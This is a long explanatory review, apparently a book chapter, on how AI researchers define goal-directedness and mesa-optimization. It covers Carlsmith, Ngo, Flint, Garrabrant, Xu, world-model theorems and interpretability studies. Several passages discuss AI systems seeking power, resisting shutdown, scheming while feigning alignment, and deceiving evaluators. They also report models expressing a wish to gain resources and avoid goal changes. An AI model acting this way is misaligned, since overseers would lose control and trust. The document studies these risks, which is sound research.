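Carlsmith used three criteria to pick out the systems to which the argument about power-seeking applies. The first, advanced capability, requires a system to outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring significant power today, such as scientific research or persuasion. The other two concern how the system chooses what to do. It engages in agentic planning if it uses a model of the world to form plans that serve its objectives, and then carries them out. It has strategic awareness if that model represents fairly accurately the effects of gaining and keeping power over people and its surroundings. Such a system could predict the results of resisting shutdown about as well as people can, and would use the prediction in its plans.

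He responded directly to the 2019 definition by not requiring an explicitly represented objective function. He also didn't require objectives to be simple, long-term or constant. He placed no specific constraints on the algorithm, which only has to be close enough to planning with a model, at some level of abstraction, to justify the same predictions. His account is less purely structural than that of Hubinger and colleagues because very different mechanisms can qualify.

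By this standard, the game-playing programs AlphaGo and MuZero are agentic planners. As far as Carlsmith could tell, various self-driving cars are too. Thermostats, bottle caps and forest fires are not. He left the StarCraft player AlphaStar undecided, because it carries out complex strategies but might not be doing anything like representing their long-term results. A language model that writes out a business plan on request qualifies only if it produces the plan to promote an objective of its own. None of the planners listed here has strategic awareness; AlphaGo, for example, models only the Go board.

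Strategic awareness concerns what an agent knows about power, while scale concerns how much the later results of having power count for it. In the computer example, an agent with a discount of 0.99 would gain 89 by buying the computer, but it won't buy one if its model of the world contains no computers for sale. An agent with a discount of 0.9 may understand the offer and still turn it down. Carlsmith left scale out of his definitions and treated it as a fact about particular objectives, which engineers might try to keep short-term. He expected this to be difficult because people will want to automate long-term work, such as running companies, and because training on tasks with many steps seems likely to produce long-term objectives by default.

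Even a system with all three properties need not seek power. Carlsmith imagined a system that runs an electrical grid and, because of a flaw in its objectives, sends electricity only to town A and not to town B in certain storms. This is harmful, but the system becomes much more dangerous if it starts to break into other computers to improve its calculations, or resists removal. It might never consider such plans, but its planning would then have to keep passing over options that are useful according to its own model. Carlsmith called training for this "a delicate dance".

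He answered the objection that most people aren't especially power-hungry by saying that this depends on how hard power is to get. Few people devote their lives to founding a billion-dollar company, but most would cross the street to pick up a billion-dollar cheque. He also warned that his own concepts might mislead. A system could count as "planning" in a loose sense while the prediction about power requires a stricter one, and people can switch from the loose sense to the strict one during an argument without anyone noticing.

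### Five tests

In 2021 Adam Shimi and his co-authors reviewed what AI safety researchers, philosophers and psychologists had written about goal-directedness, and drew from it five tests for a definition. The definition shouldn't count every utility function as a goal. It should help us explain systems by their goals, and the more goal-directed a system is, the more these explanations should improve on mechanical ones. More goal-directed systems should adapt better to changes in their environment, and their goals should cover longer timescales. Finally, a goal-directed system needs only minimal ability to achieve its goal, but a more goal-directed one should move towards its goal more efficiently.

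Ngo's list does well on the reviewers' tests. He defines goals in terms of the system's own concepts, which rules out arbitrary utility functions, though nobody could say exactly what a network's concepts are. Planning and consequentialism amount to an internal search, so we can explain the system's behaviour by its mechanism as well as by its goal. His flexibility criterion covers adaptation, and his scale criterion covers timescale. Because Ngo looks at what happens inside the system, it can be goal-directed and still fail to achieve its goal. A system that plans, compares outcomes and adapts should also be fairly efficient. But these results are weaker evidence for the list than they seem, because the reviewers drew their tests partly from it.

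The test for timescale came almost entirely from AI safety. The psychologists' devaluation test doesn't require a long timescale, and a rat's lever press can pass it even if the food arrives a second later. It seems better to treat scale as a condition for dangerous goal-directedness than as part of having a goal. The same goes for self-awareness, which no other work in the review required. A chess program can compare the results of its moves without representing itself as a computer in a room, although it would need some such representation to resist being switched off.

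The reviewers' main complaint was that Ngo says more about how goal-directedness arises than about what a goal-directed system will do. They saw more promise in two behavioural proposals. One was a version of Fernandez's idea that a system is goal-directed if utility maximization is the most efficient way to describe it. The other, by Vanessa Kosoy, takes the length of the shortest program that achieves the goal equally well and subtracts the length of a description of the goal. Ngo replied that how goal-directedness arises matters more for now, because researchers had no human-level AI to observe and deceptive systems would make observed behaviour unreliable. He added that anyone who found a dangerous system would need to know how to train a different one. The reviewers answered that we first need a definition we can check in a given system. Both sides seem right about what they need, but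 Ngo's list doesn't provide such a definition.

Shah and another reader questioned the whole method. They would rather look for a definition under which the arguments about AI risk hold, and conclude that the arguments are wrong if there isn't one.

Ngo's list also has no thresholds or weights. Suppose one system scores 9 out of 10 on five of the abilities and 0 on consequentialism, while another scores 5 on all six. The first is more goal-directed by average score, at 7.5 against 5. If we multiply the scores instead, the first gets 0 and the second 15,625. Ngo suggested counting a system as goal-directed if it scores highly on most of the abilities, which favours the first. Multiplying seems more accurate for predicting power-seeking, because a system that doesn't choose by outcomes has no reason to buy the computer, however well it plans.

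### Finishing long tasks and caring about the long run

In his 2022 interview with Filan, Ngo expected AI systems to outperform people first on tasks that take minutes or hours, and only later on tasks that take six months or a year. This forecast is about competence, and systems have since progressed in that order. In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, published on 18 November 2026, OpenAI estimated that in October its agents completed 46% of their assigned research tasks without help, up from 23% in March, counting only tasks that would take a person two to four hours. In *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, Kahn (2026) described an earlier OpenAI report, from September, in which more than half of the agents' successes on tasks of four to eight hours had needed at least one human intervention.

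Such figures don't measure scale in Ngo's sense. An agent could spend eight hours repairing a program by fixing whichever error appears next, without looking further ahead, while another could make a purchase in a second because of its expected effects in ten years. Task length and scale are probably connected, since looking ahead often helps with long tasks, and Carlsmith expected training on such tasks to give a system longer-term objectives. But a rising success rate on long tasks is only indirect evidence that this has happened.

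More direct evidence would come from an agent's choices. Ngo and colleagues cite experiments in which larger language models, and models with more training on human feedback, expressed a greater desire to acquire resources and to avoid changes to their goals. A model's stated preferences may only repeat views from its training text, so a better experiment would offer the agent something like the computer. The experimenter would keep the task and the price the same and vary only how long the returns continue after the task ends. If the agent buys more often when the returns last longer, and nobody has instructed it to value them, distant consequences affect its choices. If it never buys, it may be short-sighted, or it may not have worked out that the computer keeps producing returns, so the experimenter would also have to check whether it can predict them.

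## 2020–2025: Whether goal-directed behaviour requires goal-directed structure

The reviewers of Ngo's list wanted a definition that people could check in a given system. Alex Flint had proposed one in 2020 that requires no knowledge of plans or objectives. *The ground of optimization* defines an optimizing system as a physical system that tends to move from a wide range of starting configurations, its basin of attraction, to a much smaller set of target configurations, even if something disturbs it on the way. Tugby (2024), in *The property of goal-directedness*, dates philosophers' interest in goals back to the 1940s, when industry began to use cybernetic systems, which correct themselves by feedback.

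### A program that recovers

Flint's first example is a program that computes the square root of 2 by gradient descent. It looks for the lowest point of (x² − 2)², which is zero when x² = 2. The slope of this function is 4x(x² − 2), and the program repeatedly moves its estimate a little way downhill. With a step size of 0.1 (Flint used 0.001), each update is

x ← x − 0.1 · 4x(x² − 2).

Starting from 1, the estimate goes to 1.4, 1.422 and 1.409, getting closer to the answer, about 1.414, each time. If somebody pauses the program and changes the estimate to 1.8, the next values are 0.907, 1.334, 1.452 and 1.389, so it soon approaches the same answer again. Most programs would crash or give a wrong result if someone changed a variable they were using.

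Some starting points lie outside the basin. From 3, the estimate jumps to −5.4 and then to about 53, and never comes back. From −1, it moves toward the negative square root instead. Flint says that a system pushed out of its basin "dies".

He applies the definition to whole systems, without separating the optimizer from what it acts on. A tree growing in a sealed patch of ground qualifies. If we strip its leaves, cut off a branch or even fell it at the base, it grows back towards full size, although no part of the tree controls the rest. Filan's bottle cap doesn't qualify, because it only keeps water inside the bottle if the water starts there. The target set is therefore no smaller than the set of starting points, and a molecule placed outside has no tendency to return.

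| System | Optimizing system in Flint's sense | Optimizer in the search sense |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent on (x² − 2)² | Yes | Yes |
| Ball rolling in a valley | Yes, weakly | No |
| Growing tree | Yes | No |
| Water in a capped bottle | No | No |
| Billiard balls bouncing on a table | No, because a nudge changes where they stop | No |
| Weak Go player facing a master | Not with winning as the target | Yes |

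Filan had also asked whether his liver is an optimizer, and Flint declined to answer. In Flint's view, the person and the economy together form an optimizing system that tends to raise the person's bank balance, and asking whether the liver is the part doing the optimizing makes no more sense than asking whether a planet or its star is doing the orbiting. This avoids the counterexample, but an engineer deciding whether to deploy a network wants to know about the network itself, not only about the larger system that includes its surroundings.

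Other objections concern what the definition includes and excludes. One commenter described a program that finds the lowest point of a function by algebra. The program solves an optimization problem, but it calculates the answer directly, so there is no intermediate estimate to disturb. A reviewer pointed out that epidemics and runaway global warming would count as optimizing systems, though they call for very different remedies from AI. The reviewer wanted to add learning to the definition, because an agent can steer many different worlds without knowing beforehand which one it is in. *Defining optimization* lists simple attractors, such as the ball in the valley, among the hard cases, because most people care about optimization for being unusual or impressive.

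A more basic problem with Flint's definition is that it covers success, and a system can have a goal without succeeding. A weak Go player facing a master thinks about each move and wants to win, but the master beats him from nearly any position, even if somebody shifts a few stones. Under the definition, the two players and the board therefore form an optimizing system whose target is the weak player's defeat. Rohin Shah liked being able to state the argument for AI risk without mentioning search or a mesa-objective, but he considered it a weakness that the framework leaves out what a system is trying to do.

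### Shimi's argument from safety

Flint defined optimization by behaviour, and in the same year Adam Shimi argued that goal-directedness has to be defined that way too. Researchers want to know whether advanced AI must be goal-directed, and whether making it less so would make it safer. Shimi argued that safety and usefulness depend only on what a system does. If two systems do the same thing in every possible environment, they are equally safe, even if one contains a gigantic lookup table and the other a little person pulling levers. Calling only one of them goal-directed would make goal-directedness a worse guide to safety. Shimi accepted that people usually have to read a system's code to find out how it will behave, but he thought the code was only a means of working out goal-directedness and didn't belong in the definition.

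One commenter objected that even if safety depends only on behaviour, it doesn't follow that everything we use to predict safety does too. For example, whether a car arrives depends on how it moves, but we can predict this partly from the fuel in its tank, which is a fact about its insides. Goals could similarly be causes of behaviour. Ngo used anger as an example. Two people can be equally angry but not equally dangerous, perhaps because one of them is tired and goes to bed. Defining anger by behaviour would also cause trouble with people who fantasize about punching someone or who only pretend to be angry. Shimi conceded that his argument probably failed, though he still wanted to give two systems with the same behaviour the same degree of goal-directedness.

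Ngo's better example was AlphaGo. Its value network, which judges positions, plays Go well even without the search, so someone watching a few games might not be able to tell whether the full program or the value network alone was playing. But knowing which it was would help a great deal in predicting moves in positions nobody had seen yet, such as one where the outcome depends on a long forced sequence.

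Shimi answered that by "behaviour" he meant everything a system would do in every situation, including on those boards. Ngo thought this made the definition useless in practice, because nobody will ever have that information. He also couldn't see how anyone would build two generally intelligent systems that always behaved alike without giving them much the same cognition, and he said such a remote case shouldn't shape our everyday concepts. His objection seems right about AI systems of any complexity, but it shows only that a researcher who adopts Shimi's definition will end up studying the same internal structure as one who rejects it, not that the definition is false.

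Shimi (2021), in *Goal-Directedness and Behavior, Redux*, took a more modest position. He argued that people worry about a range of behaviours, such as resisting correction, and need to understand that range whichever kind of definition they prefer, because a structural definition is useful only if the structure constrains behaviour. He denied being a behaviourist, since the intentional stance attributes beliefs and desires to a system. He also said he could be wrong about whether anyone can describe the range of behaviours precisely.

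A commenter then asked how a range of behaviours could identify a system with a goal, since such a system could deceive observers by choosing to act for a while in any way it was physically capable of. Shimi replied that the system must eventually behave in a goal-directed way, or it won't achieve its goal. This answers the objection to the definition, but it helps little if an evaluator has to judge the system before then. Shimi agreed that structural evidence of honesty would help, but wasn't sure that anyone could detect deception that way.

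### Starting from intuitions or from the danger

This dispute reflected another about what a definition should fit. Shimi thought there was a core concept of goal-directedness, close to the one we apply to people, and that researchers should find it before adapting it to AI safety. He compared this with the computer scientist Joseph Halpern's work on causation, which begins with philosophers' puzzle cases and then adjusts the formal concept to suit a particular use.

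Ngo preferred to start from the danger. Some possible AI systems would be dangerous in a way that seems to involve agency, and they would probably share some kinds of thinking, such as making long-term plans. Researchers could look for the traits that add a lot of danger but little capability, then design training that prevents them. He did not expect this to produce a formal definition, just as there is no formal definition of a table or of democracy.

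The two methods can give different answers. Intuitively, a chess program that looks ahead is trying to win, so a definition based on intuition should include it. Someone working backwards from the danger could exclude it, because it cannot take being switched off into account. Shimi came to think that his distinction was shaky, since people who start from intuitions about superintelligence are already thinking about the danger. Even so, a definition built to fit the argument for AI risk makes it easier to show that goal-directed systems are dangerous but harder to show that anyone will build one. If the definition includes long-term planning and a willingness to gain power, most of what remains to be argued is whether real systems satisfy it.

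### Garrabrant's question

If behaviour and structure always went together, it wouldn't matter much which of them we used to define goal-directedness. In 2019, Scott Garrabrant asked whether agent-like behaviour implies agent-like architecture. He suggested that such an architecture might consist of a model of the world, a goal, and a search over possible outputs for one that the model predicts will lead to the goal. He said the question was not well specified, and hoped that trying to make the answer "yes" would show what the terms ought to mean. The wiki page *Agent structure problem* describes the idea as a conjecture that nobody has yet formalised, and adds that John Wentworth later offered a bounty for progress on his own version.

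An obvious counterexample is a lookup table that lists the right action for every possible history of observations. Garrabrant didn't accept it, because somebody would have to produce the table, and perhaps the only way to do that is to search. Chess has tables like this, which give the outcome of best play for every ending with up to seven pieces. A program can read its moves from them without searching, but other programs had to work through all the positions to compute them. Garrabrant's longer conjecture was therefore that the agent-like architecture must be in the program, in its causal history, or in whatever process brought the program to our attention.

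A commenter asked about a wasp that always responds to the same stimulus with the same routine. Its behaviour looks purposeful, but the only search seems to have happened during its ancestors' evolution. Garrabrant was willing to count evolution as an agent-like architecture, though he suspected that it might not get much further than the wasp without producing an animal that does its own searching.

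Including the history makes the conjecture more plausible but much less useful for AI. Training is a search, so every trained network, even one that only follows simple rules, has a search in its history. To learn anything about mesa-optimizers, researchers need a version of the conjecture about the trained network itself.

### What a limit on size rules out

The size of a lookup table gives a reason to hope for such a version. Suppose a robot receives one yes-or-no observation at each step, and the right action may depend on everything it has observed so far. After 30 observations there are 2³⁰ possible histories, so the table needs about 1.07 billion entries for the last step alone. After 40, it needs about 1.1 trillion. No real system can store a table covering hours of video, so a system that handles such input must produce its behaviour from something far smaller.

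This doesn't mean that it searches. For example, a robot might turn left after an even number of yeses and right after an odd number. Its behaviour over 30 steps would fill the whole table, but it needs only one bit of memory, which it flips at every yes, and it makes no comparisons.

A limit on program size rules out nearly all conceivable behaviour. With two actions, there are 2 to the power of 1,073,741,824 ways to fill in the entries for the last step, while programs a million bits long can produce at most 2 to the power of 1,000,000 of them. A real system's behaviour must therefore have some regularity that a short program can exploit. That regularity might be a goal and a way of pursuing it, or it might be a few good rules. To decide between them, we would need to know which tasks have no good short set of rules, and how strongly training favours one kind of short program over another.

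### Xu's conjectures

In *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Goal-Directedness*, Mark Xu (2021) broke the general question into more specific ones. He starts with an analogy from computer science. A finite automaton is a simple machine with a limited number of internal states that reads symbols one at a time. A deterministic automaton is always in exactly one state, whereas a nondeterministic one can follow several possibilities at once. Every nondeterministic automaton has a deterministic equivalent that accepts the same inputs, so nobody can tell which kind a machine is from its inputs and outputs alone.

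But the deterministic version may have to be exponentially larger. Suppose the task is to report whether the thirtieth symbol from the end was a 1, without knowing in advance where the end will be. A nondeterministic automaton can do this with 31 states. A deterministic one has to keep track of the last 30 symbols, which takes 2³⁰ states. Xu would call a machine that does this task behaviourally nondeterministic, because that is the simpler description of its behaviour, even if the machine were actually built as the deterministic version. Whether it is mechanistically nondeterministic depends on how it works inside.

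Xu called an agent mechanistically goal-directed if we can roughly separate it into a goal and an optimization process that pursues it. He left out far-sightedness, which the 2021 reviewers had included. He thought far-sighted agents were more dangerous but no more goal-directed, since their mechanisms might differ from those of short-sighted agents by only one discount parameter, as with the agents deciding whether to buy a computer.

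His main conjecture is that an agent that is behaviourally goal-directed will also be mechanistically goal-directed. It has two halves, each with further conjectures under it:

- An agent that tends to achieve its goal contains an explicit optimization process. If it achieves the goal efficiently, the process applies a lot of optimization power, and if it does so reliably, the process is robust.
- An agent that appears to have one of a small number of likely goals represents that goal explicitly. If the goal carries over to new situations in the way people want, the agent has formulated it in high-level concepts, and if the goal is large in scale and long-term, it is simple.

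Xu didn't try to prove any of these, and expected them to need assumptions such as a complicated enough goal and a varied enough environment. They clearly do, since Barnett's agent can behave like a key-maximizer without any optimization process. Xu also asked how much "cached optimization" (search already done during training) heuristics can hold. This is probably the hardest question for the main conjecture. If they can hold a great deal, an agent could pursue complicated goals in varied environments without any optimization process for researchers to find.

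### What a general agent must have learned

In *General agents contain world models* (2025), Richens, Abel and colleagues proved a result of this type, but only for one of Garrabrant's three ingredients. They showed that an agent able to achieve a wide enough range of goals over many steps must have learned how its environment works. Anyone who can give the agent goals and watch its choices can extract that knowledge, whatever the agent's architecture or training.

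The theorem applies to environments with a finite number of states and at least two actions, where the agent can get from any state to any other and sees the state fully. The probability P that a given action leads from one state to another never changes. The agent takes a goal as input and chooses its actions without randomness. A goal can be a single sub-goal (reaching some state immediately, at the next step or eventually), a sequence of sub-goals, or a choice between several sequences. The depth n is the largest number of sub-goals in a sequence. For every goal up to depth n, the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance, where δ is called its failure rate.

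The proof works by offering the agent bets. Suppose we want to know how often a sticky door opens when a robot pushes it. We give the robot a choice of two goals. The first is to raise its left arm, then push the door on 100 separate occasions and have it open at most r times. The second is to raise its right arm, then do the same and have the door open more than r times. The arm it raises shows which goal it is pursuing. A competent robot raises its right arm when r is 0 and its left when r is 100. If the door opens 30% of the time, the robot switches arms when r reaches 30, so an observer can work out the probability from the switching point. A less competent robot may switch a little early or late, which makes the estimate less exact.

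Richens and colleagues proved that this kind of procedure gives an estimate P̂ for every transition in the environment, with

|P̂ − P| ≤ √[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))].

If P is 0.5 and the agent always does as well as the best possible agent at depth 201, the error is at most √(0.5/200) = 0.05. Lowering this limit to 0.01 requires a depth of 5,001. A failure rate of one half at depth 201 raises the limit only to about 0.07, so even an unreliable agent must have learned a good deal if it can pursue long sequences of goals. But for a transition with a probability of 0.001, the limit at depth 201 is about 0.003, three times the probability, so the agent may know almost nothing about how rare the event is.

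There is an exception for short-sighted agents. If an agent receives only goals that it must achieve with its next move, then to choose perfectly it needs to know which action is most likely to work, but not how likely that is. It would make the same choice between chances of 90% and 20% as between 51% and 50%. Richens and colleagues proved that nobody can narrow down any transition probability from the choices of an agent that is optimal only for such goals. The exception doesn't cover an agent that discounts later rewards heavily but still plans several steps ahead.

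They also tested a version of the method on agents trained in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. The agents all failed completely at some goals, so they did not meet the theorem's competence assumption. The method still recovered the probabilities with a small average error, which fell roughly in proportion to 1/√n as the agents learned to handle deeper goals.

The theorem doesn't show that the agent searches. It would also apply to a gigantic lookup table that achieved all these goals, because the table's entries would have to depend on the probabilities, which an observer could recover with the same bets. Richens and colleagues said they had proved that the agent's policy contains a world model, "not its specific use (e.g. for planning)". The theorem also doesn't show that the agent has its own objective. The goals come from outside, with a new one for each bet, and the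 observer has to know what they are. Such an agent could drop each goal as soon as the task was over. The theorem shows that general competence requires knowledge of consequences. Carlsmith's planners and Ngo's both need this knowledge, but a system could also have it without planning.

Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, removed two of the assumptions. The result still holds if the agent can't see the state fully. It also holds if the agent acts partly at random, provided its failure rate is below one half. At one half, an agent could choose between the two goals in every bet by tossing a coin, and nothing could be learned from its choices. For agents that don't act at random, Cifuentes showed that goals offering just two alternatives are enough, which greatly reduces the number of goals the agent has to be good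 at.

Cifuentes pointed out an odd consequence of the extension to hidden states. If every state looks the same to the agent, it can still do as well as possible on these goals by making the right first move and then wandering at random, because it has unlimited time and will eventually push the door often enough. It may achieve a goal without knowing it. The theorem still applies, because the agent needs the probabilities to make the right first move, but hardly anyone would call its wandering a pursuit of the goal. Cifuentes expected that the result might fail if the agent also had to be quick.

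### Whether goals are separate things inside an AI

Garrabrant's two remaining ingredients were a goal and a search. Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, argued that we shouldn't expect to find a goal as a distinct object inside an AI, and that it might not matter much if we did. They were responding to an argument about scheming, in which an AI pretends to share its developers' aims while planning to gain power. The argument was that far more possible goals would lead an AI to scheme than to behave well sincerely, so training is likely to give it one of those goals. Belrose and Pope replied that similar counting would predict that networks always memorize their training examples and never generalize, which is false. Belrose later explained that their case against inner goals was a fallback for readers who still thought some form of counting was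 legitimate.

Belrose and Pope reject what they call goal realism, the view that an AI's goal is more fundamental than its behaviour and explains it, as if the AI had a slot containing the goal and an engine that would pursue any goal put there. They defend goal reductionism, the view that an AI learns many heuristics that different situations trigger, and that "goal" is a word people use to summarize the resulting behaviour. They were answering Carlsmith's report on scheming, which had already distinguished "clean" goal-directedness, where the goal is separate from the engine that pursues it, from a "messy" kind without that separation.

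One of their reasons is that an engine that can pursue any goal has to retain information that is useless for its present goal, in case it needs it for another. A maze robot that only goes to the exit can remember one route, but a robot that might have to go anywhere needs the whole map. Training a network for a particular job should therefore produce something more specialized.

Belrose and Pope also argue that a system's inner objective may be a poor guide to its behaviour. In their example, a language model proposes N plans for an operation, a classifier estimates how likely each plan is to end in a malpractice lawsuit, and the hospital's system picks the plan with the lowest estimate. This system satisfies the 2019 definition, and its objective appears to be avoiding lawsuits. If N becomes enormous, they expect it to find plans that exploit the classifier's errors, such as having the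 staff clean the operating theatre for ever and never operate, rather than to start blackmailing administrators.

Suppose one proposal in a thousand is a plan of that sort, and the classifier always rates it safest. With N = 10, the system chooses such a plan about 1% of the time. With N = 10,000, it does so almost every time. The objective is the same in both cases, so Belrose and Pope are right that we can't predict the behaviour from the objective alone. We also need to know what plans the language model proposes and how many. But the example also shows that the inner objective can matter a great deal. A researcher who had studied the classifier could predict the empty operating theatre before anyone raised N, while one who had only seen the system's behaviour at N = 10 would have little reason to expect it. It would be a mistake to assume that the classifier measures what the objective's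 label, "avoid lawsuits", describes.

The best reply to Belrose and Pope's general position came from a commenter who accepted much of it. The commenter argued that even if goals reduce to something simpler, they might reduce to a mechanism rather than to behaviour. Training a system as a whole can also produce separate parts, just as evolution shaped whole organisms with specialized organs. The commenter thought that Belrose and Pope's conclusion was probably mostly true of language models and false of humans, and doubted that current networks gain much from an internal general-purpose search. Belrose answered that behaviourism is more plausible for AI than for people, because common training algorithms directly make some actions more likely and others less so. Training does work this way, but that is compatible with any internal structure that produces the favoured actions.

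The argument from efficiency is stronger for a system trained to do one job than for an agent that accepts a new goal from every user. Such an agent has to hold a lot of information that its current task doesn't require, as the world-model theorem shows for simple environments. It also needs some way to take in the goal and use it to guide everything else it does, so it has something like a goal slot, although its users supply the goal.

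Researchers can test whether a system has a mechanism that stores its goal. Flint calls a system retargetable if a microscopic change turns it into an equally robust system with a different target. A robot that carries a vase to one spot will carry it to another if somebody alters a few numbers in its memory. No such change will make a ball roll to a different part of a valley, and changing the shape of a tree's leaves would require editing the genes in all its cells at once. *Goal-Directed Behaviour and its Implications for Superintelligence* (2026) likewise proposes interventions to distinguish systems that merely appear to have goals from those with mechanisms that store them. If changing a few of a network's activations made it pursue a different target just as skilfully, it would be hard to argue that its goal was only a summary of its behaviour.

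## 2022–2025: Search and optimization found inside trained networks

In 2019 there was no known example of a network that had learned to search without being designed to. From 2022 researchers looked inside trained networks for search algorithms and for stored goals that could be changed. One early study examined transformers, the type of network behind most language models. In *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2022) reported that small transformers can learn to carry out gradient descent on examples in their input, and called these networks mesa-optimizers.

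### A layer that learns from examples

A language model can often pick up a task from a few examples in its input, without any change to its weights. Researchers call this in-context learning. For example, given three English words with their French translations and then a fourth English word, the model will probably translate the fourth. Von Oswald and colleagues studied a very simple version, in which the input contains pairs (x, y) that follow a rule y = wx and the network has to predict y for a new x.

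We can solve this task by gradient descent on w. If the loss is half the average squared error, one step changes w by

Δw = −(η/N) Σ (w xᵢ − yᵢ) xᵢ,

where N is the number of examples and η is the step size. Take the points (1, 2) and (2, 4), a starting weight of 0 and a step size of 0.4. The errors are −2 and −4. Multiplied by their x values, they become −2 and −8, which add up to −10. So Δw is 0.2 × 10 = 2, the new weight is 2, and the prediction for x = 3 is 6.

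A transformer contains attention layers, which let each item in the input draw on the others. From each item the layer computes a key k, a value v and a query q, using learned weights. In a simplified version called linear attention, the layer then adds to the item with query q the amount

P Σ vᵢ (kᵢ · q),

where P is another learned weight. Suppose the weights are such that kᵢ = xᵢ, q is the new x, vᵢ = w xᵢ − yᵢ and P = η/N. The layer then adds

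(η/N) Σ (w xᵢ − yᵢ)(xᵢ · x) = −Δw · x.

This is the negative of the change that the gradient step would make to the prediction. For the two points above and x = 3, it is 0.2 × [(−2)(3) + (−4)(6)] = −6. Multiplying by −1 at the end gives 6, the same answer as before.

To check whether training finds such weights, von Oswald and colleagues trained a single linear attention layer on a stream of random tasks. In most experiments, each task had ten examples of ten numbers each. The trained layer's predictions almost exactly matched those of one gradient step with the best fixed step size. Its weights also matched the constructed ones after a simple rescaling, and a layer with weights halfway between the two sets performed equally well.

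The layer and the gradient step also failed in the same way when the inputs were larger than in training. In the example, a step size of 0.4 gives exactly the right weight for the points (1, 2) and (2, 4), but it is too large for (1, 2) and (3, 6). There it takes the weight from 0 to 4, so the prediction for 3 is 12 instead of 6.

Transformers with several linear attention layers generally did better than the same number of plain gradient steps. Their behavior closely matched a variant of gradient descent that also transforms the inputs at each step. The match was less close for ordinary transformers, which use a more complicated kind of attention.

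### Is the layer an optimizer?

Hubinger and colleagues counted gradient descent as search, so a network that carries it out seems to meet their definition. One commenter, davidad, called the result strong evidence "that mesa-optimizers are real in practice", according to the forum post *Paper: Transformers learn in-context by gradient descent*. But the network fits the definition awkwardly, because the options are supposed to be values of w, and the layer goes straight from the examples to the prediction without computing the new w. A single layer also takes only one step, in a direction given by a fixed formula, without trying out any alternatives.

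The objective is harder to find, because nothing in the layer computes the squared error. The layer computes a function that happens to be the slope of that error, and another commenter, nostalgebraist, thought it "vacuous" to call this an optimizer. On this view, an optimizer has to be able to adapt to a different objective, because otherwise we can call any program an optimizer of whatever its behaviour happens to maximize. If we wanted to minimize the average absolute error instead, the gradient would depend on whether each prediction is too high or too low, but not by how much, and the first step for our two points would take the weight to 0.6. No examples in the input would make the trained layer switch to this gradient.

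The 2019 definition doesn't require an optimizer to accept other objectives, so this is an argument for a stricter definition. It seems reasonable, but it raises the question of how much of a network we can alter before we have replaced its optimizer instead of giving it a new objective.

Even people who accept the label often deny that the result matters much for safety. The layer's objective measures the fit between numbers in its input, and the layer only takes steps that improve that fit. It doesn't predict what its output will cause, so it has no basis for seeking resources or resisting being switched off. The result still counts against the view that gradient descent could never produce a network that runs its own optimization algorithm.

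### Evidence from large language models

Von Oswald and colleagues trained their networks only on regression tasks and expected their findings to explain only part of in-context learning. Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023), in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, argued that we can learn little from such networks about language models, which are trained on ordinary text.

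One of their reasons is that the constructed weights look nothing like real ones. In a model the size of LLaMA-7B, more than 99.99% of the entries in the matrices that produce keys and queries would have to be zero, but the real matrices have far fewer entries close to zero. The construction also requires P to equal η/N, which changes with the number of examples N, and nobody has explained how a model with fixed weights would adjust it.

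A plain gradient step averages over all the examples, so their order makes no difference, whereas a language model's answers depend heavily on the order of the examples in its prompt. Shen and colleagues also tested this difference by giving LLaMA-7B eight examples in ten different orders and training copies of the model on the same examples by gradient descent. The two methods differed in how sensitive they were to order, and they changed the model's output probabilities in different ways. These results are evidence against the claim that giving a model examples is equivalent to training it on them. They are less conclusive about whether some part of the model runs a similar algorithm on an internal summary of the examples, and Shen and colleagues call the equivalence an open hypothesis.

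Researchers disagree about which algorithm even the small networks learn. *Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression* (2023) argues that they learn a second-order method, which uses the curvature of the loss to set its steps. For the points (1, 2) and (3, 6), such a method would cut the step size from 0.4 to 0.2 and reach the correct weight of 2 in one step. It would still be an algorithm for minimizing squared error, so the dispute matters little for the definition.

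### A maze network with a movable target

A regression layer takes no actions, so studying one can't teach us much about goals in the world. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) examines a network that moves a mouse through mazes. Langosco and colleagues had trained it with cheese always somewhere in the five-by-five block of squares in the top-right corner. When the cheese is elsewhere, the mouse sometimes goes to it and sometimes heads for the corner.

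Mini and colleagues took about 5,000 mazes in which the mouse had to choose between the two. Always guessing "cheese" would have been right 71.4% of the time, while a simple statistical model that used three distances predicted the choice with 82.4% accuracy. One of these was the straight-line distance from the decision point to the cheese, which helped predict the choice even after accounting for the number of steps to the cheese. Straight-line distance should not affect the choice of an agent that compares the lengths of its routes, since it ignores walls. The network seems to respond partly to the cheese being nearby, which looks more like a heuristic than a search over routes.

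Mini and colleagues then looked for where the network represents the cheese. About halfway through the network, its activations form 128 grids of 16 by 16 numbers, called channels, each corresponding roughly to a map of the maze. In 11 of these channels, the high values moved with the cheese. To test whether the network used this information, they replaced the activations in those channels with those from other mazes. The most likely move at the decision point changed in 40% of 200 mazes when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, compared with 11% when it was in the same place. The channels therefore affect behaviour mostly, but not entirely, through the position of the cheese.

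Changing just one of the 32,768 activations to a large positive value was often enough to send the mouse towards the corresponding part of the maze, past the real cheese. To measure this effect, the researchers calculated the average probability per step (a geometric mean) of going directly to the chosen square. Averaged over all squares in small mazes without cheese, it was 0.647 for an edit to one channel and 0.695 for edits to all eleven. If every step of a ten-step path had a probability of 0.695, the mouse would complete the path without a mistake less than 3% of the time.

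Squares far from the route to the top-right corner were harder to target. Putting real cheese on a square worked better than any edit, so the network must also track cheese in ways the researchers hadn't found.

This is a partial case of the retargeting that Flint described. The network has something like a slot for the cheese's position, which is more than we would expect from Belrose and Pope's view of goals. But the slot is spread over several channels, competes with a pull towards the corner, and works better for some targets than for others. Nobody showed that the network compares routes, so it may represent a goal without being an optimizer in the search sense.

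### Looking ahead in chess

The chess program Leela Chess Zero is the opposite partial case, with evidence of planning but no movable goal. Leela normally combines a neural network with a hand-coded search. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) studies the network without the search, which still plays very well. The network is a transformer that processes each of the board's 64 squares as a separate item, so researchers can examine what information it keeps at each square.

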